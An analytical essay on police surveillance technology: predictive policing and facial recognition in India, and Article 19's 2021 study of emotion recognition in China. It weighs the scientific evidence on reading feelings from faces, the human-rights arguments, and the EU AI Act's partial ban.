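The Delhi police are still interested in prediction. The government says in *Manpower and Logistics Management in Delhi Police*, a 2025 report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee, that hotspot policing is current practice and that tools to forecast law-and-order events are under development. The police also held sessions where companies pitched technology. They shortlisted a predictive policing app in March 2024, and in June a system that would use past crime data to forecast where and when snatching, robbery and burglary were most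 likely. They were still looking for such products nine years after work on CMAPS began, which suggests that CMAPS had not become the forecasting system they wanted. Sriram and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the Delhi police had yet to fully exploit prediction.

An investigation by The Wire and the Pulitzer Center found people in Delhi whom the police had arrested solely because of a facial recognition match, according to *Predictive Policing in Delhi* (Savyasachi, 2025). The Wire reported that one man, arrested in March 2020 in a case that involved the technology, spent more than four and a half years in jail before getting bail. These harms are serious, but they come from identifying suspects after a crime, so they are not evidence about hotspot forecasts.

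SFLC.in describes a similar mixture elsewhere in India. Police in Telangana can use a mobile app to check faces against a national crime database, and this is being challenged in the state's High Court. Eight large cities have installed cameras under the Safe City Project, a scheme for women's safety, and many now use software that flags supposedly suspicious behaviour. SFLC.in cites research that found most alerts were false alarms. In Odisha, an AI-equipped control centre failed to detect a stampede that killed three people at a festival, and investigators found that only 123 of its 275 cameras were working.

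The public still has little chance of finding out what data the forecasting systems use or how accurate they are. SFLC.in reports that authorities have often refused requests under India's Right to Information Act, citing commercial confidence or blanket exemptions.

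## Why did "Emotional Entanglement" call for a ban on emotion recognition?

*Emotional Entanglement* (2021), Article 19's study of the Chinese market, called for a ban for two main reasons. Marda and her co-author Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the science behind emotion recognition was wrong and that any use of the technology was incompatible with human rights.

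Emotion recognition software is supposed to infer a person's feelings from the face, voice, body or physiological signals such as heart rate, whereas facial recognition is meant to identify people. One Chinese company marketed emotion recognition as "biometrics 3.0", a natural upgrade for places that already had face recognition cameras. Marda and Ahmed chose China because its companies had capital, government customers and a record of exporting surveillance equipment. They wanted campaigners to act early, since opposition to other biometric systems had usually peaked only after they were in widespread use.

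"Emotional Entanglement" asked the international community to ban the conception, design, development, deployment, sale, import and export of emotion recognition technology. This went further than Marda's advice that the police should abandon predictive policing.

### The evidence from China

Marda and Ahmed searched two Chinese academic databases for terms such as "affective computing" and "micro-expression recognition". They also used Tianyancha, a directory of Chinese companies, which tagged 19 firms as working on emotion recognition. They kept the eight that sold products for public security, driving or education. Articles about those eight led them to another 19, for a total of 27. They then searched Google, Baidu and WeChat for news. Participants at REAL ML's 2020 workshop commented on drafts.

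This is a good way to find out what companies were selling, but it shows much less about what customers used or whether the products worked. Lenovo, for example, had education contracts in at least a dozen provinces, but emotion recognition was an optional module, so Marda and Ahmed couldn't tell how many schools had it. Alpha Hawkeye ran trials at railway stations and airports but didn't make clear whether the trials involved emotion recognition or only face recognition. Marda and Ahmed acknowledge these gaps and say that some of the companies may have closed.

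Among its public security cases, "Emotional Entanglement" describes Miaodong, a startup in Guizhou province that sold interrogation software. The software estimated blood flow and heart rate from video of a suspect's face and used them to infer emotions. It was reportedly right only half the time at first, but after police in the city of Liupanshui supplied archived interrogation videos, the company said accuracy had risen to 80%. That number means little unless someone could independently verify what the suspects felt. There is firmer evidence that police forces were supplying data for products that companies hoped to sell to them. Xinktech, a larger firm, worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of footage.

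At a 2019 expo, the insurer Ping An demonstrated a system for monitoring drivers that combined two products. One used a driver's micro-expressions, which are very brief facial movements, to predict risky driving. The other watched for inattention and fatigue. Ping An presented the system as a way to prevent accidents, but its chief scientist also praised it for speeding up the investigation of claims. A driver who accepted it as a safety device could therefore be giving evidence to an insurer. The demonstration shows what Ping An was considering, but it doesn't prove that the company ever settled a claim this way.

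The most detailed example is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which introduced a system from the camera maker Hikvision in May 2018. The system scanned students' faces every 30 seconds and classified their expressions and actions into seven emotions and six behaviours. Each student received an A, B or C. The school said the only behaviour that counted against students was resting their heads on the desk. Twenty minutes into a lesson, a screen near the teacher showed which students were inattentive.

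One student no longer dared to be absent-minded in class. Others noticed that attentive classmates sometimes got a C, and stopped taking the grades seriously. A teacher admitted to glancing at the screen but had never criticised a student because of it. But the vice principal said that students were adapting and that teachers had changed their approach. By one account, the school stopped using the system within a month. In spring 2019 the vice principal announced that the system no longer assessed facial expressions, though it still checked for heads on desks.

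Marda and Ahmed found the views of only a few students, none of whom supported these systems. At one school, students unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams. The students' views come from quotations in press reports, so we can't tell from them how common such views were. But they suggest that a system can change how people behave even if it works badly, which matters for the argument about rights.

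### Can software read feelings from a face?

Most of these products depend on Basic Emotion Theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman began developing in the 1960s. It holds that a few discrete emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have a facial expression that all cultures share. In Papua New Guinea, Ekman asked people who had no written language to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, according to the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Supporters of the theory accept that people may hide or exaggerate a feeling because of local "display rules", but they assume that a core expression exists underneath.

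Critics object to how researchers tested the theory. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, people in the main studies matched posed, static faces to an equal number of emotion words or stories. They could therefore get some answers by elimination, and posed faces may not resemble everyday expressions.

Marda and Ahmed relied most heavily on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of about 1,000 papers. Barrett and her colleagues asked whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the links were too weak and variable for anyone to tell what a person feels from their face. Barrett told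 The Times (2019) that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry.

A link between an expression and an emotion can be real and still be nearly useless for judging an individual. Suppose a classroom camera checks a student 1,000 times, and the student is angry in 40 of those moments. If the student scowls in a quarter of the angry moments and, perhaps from concentrating, in 5% of the other 960, the camera records 10 angry scowls and 48 others. Scowling is five times as likely when the student is angry, yet software that labels every scowl as anger would be wrong 48 times out of 58 and would miss 30 of the 40 angry moments.

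A later study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, supports the same conclusion. Researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

Other researchers find more regularity. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watching 2,185 short videos. The viewers also reported what they felt. The researchers identified 21 kinds of emotional experience that English and Japanese speakers shared, and could predict 12 of them from faces. When they averaged many viewers' expressions for each video, their predictions of the average feeling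 correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan (1 would be perfect).

With a recording of only one viewer, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Averaging removes the differences between people that a police officer or teacher has to deal with. The experiment also favored the technology, because viewers were told to use their faces expressively. The lead author works at Hume AI, which develops emotion-related AI. That is a reason for some care, but not for dismissing such a large dataset.

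In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate what each expression conveyed. They found 28 dimensions of meaning. This is good evidence that expressions communicate a lot, but it concerns what people see in a face, which can differ from what the person making the expression feels.

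So "discredited" is a fair description of the idea that each emotion has a distinctive, reliable facial expression, but it is too strong if it means that faces carry no information about feelings. Cowen and colleagues themselves reject the traditional six-emotion scheme as far too narrow, a criticism that also applies to software that sorted students' emotions into seven categories. Some developers now accept the main criticism. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026), which presents a new recognition method, warns that expressions are not "a reliable or universal proxy for internal emotional states".

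Many of the Chinese companies analyzed faces together with voice, posture or heart rate, and evidence about faces alone isn't enough to determine how well these combinations work. More signals might help, but a racing heart could be caused by fear, excitement or running.

### The rights at stake

Marda and Ahmed's legal argument begins with privacy. Emotion recognition collects sensitive data, often without people knowing, and any interference with privacy has to meet the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. They argue that the technology fails these tests because it gives the authorities unlimited discretion to judge people's inner lives. The argument is convincing for cameras in stations and schools, where people can't easily refuse. But they also say that every application inevitably leads to surveillance, which is hard to accept for a device that an adult chooses to use at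 home.

"Emotional Entanglement" argues that emotion recognition threatens free expression because people who know a machine is judging their faces will perform the approved emotion. It adds that free expression includes a right not to express oneself. The Hangzhou students are decent evidence that people perform for the cameras, and some students elsewhere found that they were recorded as focused if they stared straight ahead. More alarmingly, two researchers at Sichuan Police College suggested that micro-expressions could help border officers identify supporters of Tibetan independence.

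The section on protest has less evidence. Marda and Ahmed point to governments that have used surveillance to identify protesters and argue that emotion recognition would make this more arbitrary. That is plausible, but they give no example of anyone using emotion recognition at a demonstration.

Emotion recognition raises a harder legal question about self-incrimination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. A 2014 paper from a Chinese police university recommended micro-expression analysis for suspects who stayed silent. Investigators would mention names and objects connected to the crime and treat any reaction as a clue. EmoKit, another company, advertised its software to police who were struggling with stronger protections for suspects.

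A government could reply that a face is physical evidence, like a breath or blood sample. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right against self-incrimination does not cover such samples, which exist independently of a suspect's will. The analogy is weak because a blood test measures alcohol, while this software is supposed to extract what a suspect knows and has refused to say.

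As evidence of discrimination, Marda and Ahmed cite a test by Lauren Rhue using photographs of professional basketball players. Software from the Chinese company Megvii rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's rated them three times as angry. They also point out that companies had not explained how their systems would treat a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who might look distracted while listening.

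### What if the software became accurate?

If software could reliably read feelings from faces, the scientific argument would lose most of its force. Part of it would survive, because the products also infer guilt, danger or attention from those feelings, and that step could remain as unreliable as before. A perfect fear detector at an airport, for example, would mostly find people who are afraid of flying. Police researchers already know of the "Othello error", in which a truthful person shows the signs they associate with lying.

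The discrimination argument would also be weaker if emotion recognition were accurate for every group, although police could still point the cameras mainly at minorities. Accuracy would make it easier for a government to argue that a system was necessary.

If the technology worked, the arguments about privacy, expression and self-incrimination would become stronger. A student who can ignore a camera that guesses would have no defence against one that really detected boredom or contempt. Marda also told Politico that the technology conflicts with freedom of opinion, according to Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity*. The Covenant lets governments restrict how people express opinions but not what they privately think, so a machine that could expose political sympathies would be worse than one that couldn't.

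The rights argument is therefore the better basis for a lasting ban, but it depends heavily on who uses the system and whether people can refuse. Necessity and proportionality are normally tested one use at a time, so Marda and Ahmed would need to show that every use fails. Marda took that position when she told Politico that there were no ethical uses.

### Drivers and patients

Driver safety is a difficult case for Marda. A drowsiness alarm can detect frequent blinking or closed eyes, and engineers can check its output against the video. Chinese carmakers sold such alarms together with emotion recognition. One Great Wall Motors car, for example, played livelier music when it classified a reporter as angry. Marda and Ahmed discuss both functions but don't say clearly whether the ban would cover fatigue alarms, though they include "sleepy" among the labels that might intimidate people.

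The two functions can be separated. Banning alarms that wake tired drivers could lead to deaths, while banning systems that guess drivers' moods would probably do little harm at present. Feeling unsafe is one of the more useful things a car could detect, but *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports that the technology fails to do so. *Smile for the camera*, AI Now Institute's account of Ahmed's findings, describes analysing a driver's face for distress as benign, in contrast to classroom monitoring and police lie detection.

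Medical uses are an even harder case for the ban. The US company Affectiva began with a device like Google Glass, meant to help autistic people read social cues. Marda and Ahmed left such uses out of their detailed analysis, yet their ban would stop companies from even designing them. The benefits are open to doubt, since Barrett and colleagues note that teaching autistic people to recognise standard expressions does not carry over well to real life. That doubt is a reason to require trials with informed consent, but Marda and Ahmed also wanted campaigners to seek a ban on testing.

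Their best reply is that exceptions expand to cover other uses. Hangzhou No. 11 introduced face recognition for canteen payments in 2017, then used it to monitor library loans and send parents reports on what their children ate. Meezao, a company that scanned preschoolers' faces more than 1,000 times a day, promoted its product as protection against child abuse. If "safety" justifies an exception, almost any seller can claim it. This supports narrow exceptions and strict proof of benefit, but it doesn't show that a consenting patient should be denied a device that works.

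### The European ban

The European Union adopted part of what Marda and Ahmed wanted. Its AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Act's preamble cites both "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology and the imbalance of power at work and in education.

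Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, software may detect that someone is smiling but may not infer that the person is happy, Biometric Update reports in *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so drowsiness alarms for professional drivers remain legal. This deals with the driving case better than Marda and Ahmed did. The exceptions are too narrow for an employer to use them to look for burnout or depression, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

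The Hangzhou classroom system would be illegal in the EU. A system like Miaodong's would not be banned outright, because emotion recognition by police counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. An insurer could offer Ping An's system to private motorists under similar duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act also lets European companies export systems they can't sell at home, whereas Marda and Ahmed wanted to ban exports.

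The European Parliament had voted for the law to ban emotion recognition by police and at borders too, according to EUbusiness. During negotiations with national governments, Article 19 attacked their efforts to keep AI "lie-detectors" for policing and migration. The governments largely succeeded, and Access Now's *Protect Not Surveil* complains that the final ban does not apply to migration, despite documented cases of such lie detectors at borders. Hungary, Latvia and Greece had hosted trials of one, iBorderCtrl.

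When Parliament adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024, Article 19 welcomed several of its prohibitions but was disappointed that it did not ban emotion recognition completely. Article 19 repeated the call for a ban on everything from design to export. Many organisations campaigned on the Act, and there is no way to tell how much difference Article 19 or the 2021 report made.

### China and the market since 2021

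China has tightened its rules on personal data without adopting anything like the European ban. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent for its use. Cameras in public places can still collect images for public security, the use that most worried Marda and Ahmed. Rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025, but they cover systems that identify people and largely exclude software that only guesses a mood. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed that, to protect users, providers of humanlike chatbots should assess users' emotions and intervene in extreme cases. That would make a form of emotion recognition compulsory.

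Two forecasts of the emotion recognition market differed by a factor of 17. Article 19 cited a prediction that emotion recognition would be a $65 billion industry by 2024. The research firm Tractica expected emotional data to be worth $3.8 billion in 2025, up from $123 million in 2018, according to Daxue Consulting's *Emotional data in China*. The forecasts may define the market differently, but neither is a good basis for claims about how fast the technology spread. Marda and Ahmed told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that the global market was still fairly small.

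They also found that none of the companies appeared to have immediate plans to export, which weakens one of their reasons for studying China. Alpha Hawkeye had supposedly supplied countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, but they could not confirm this. They worried that firms such as Hikvision and Huawei, which already sold cameras and policing systems abroad, could add emotion recognition later. There is little evidence that this has happened on a large scale. One of the clearest changes since then came from an American company, Microsoft, which announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion inference from its public face analysis service.
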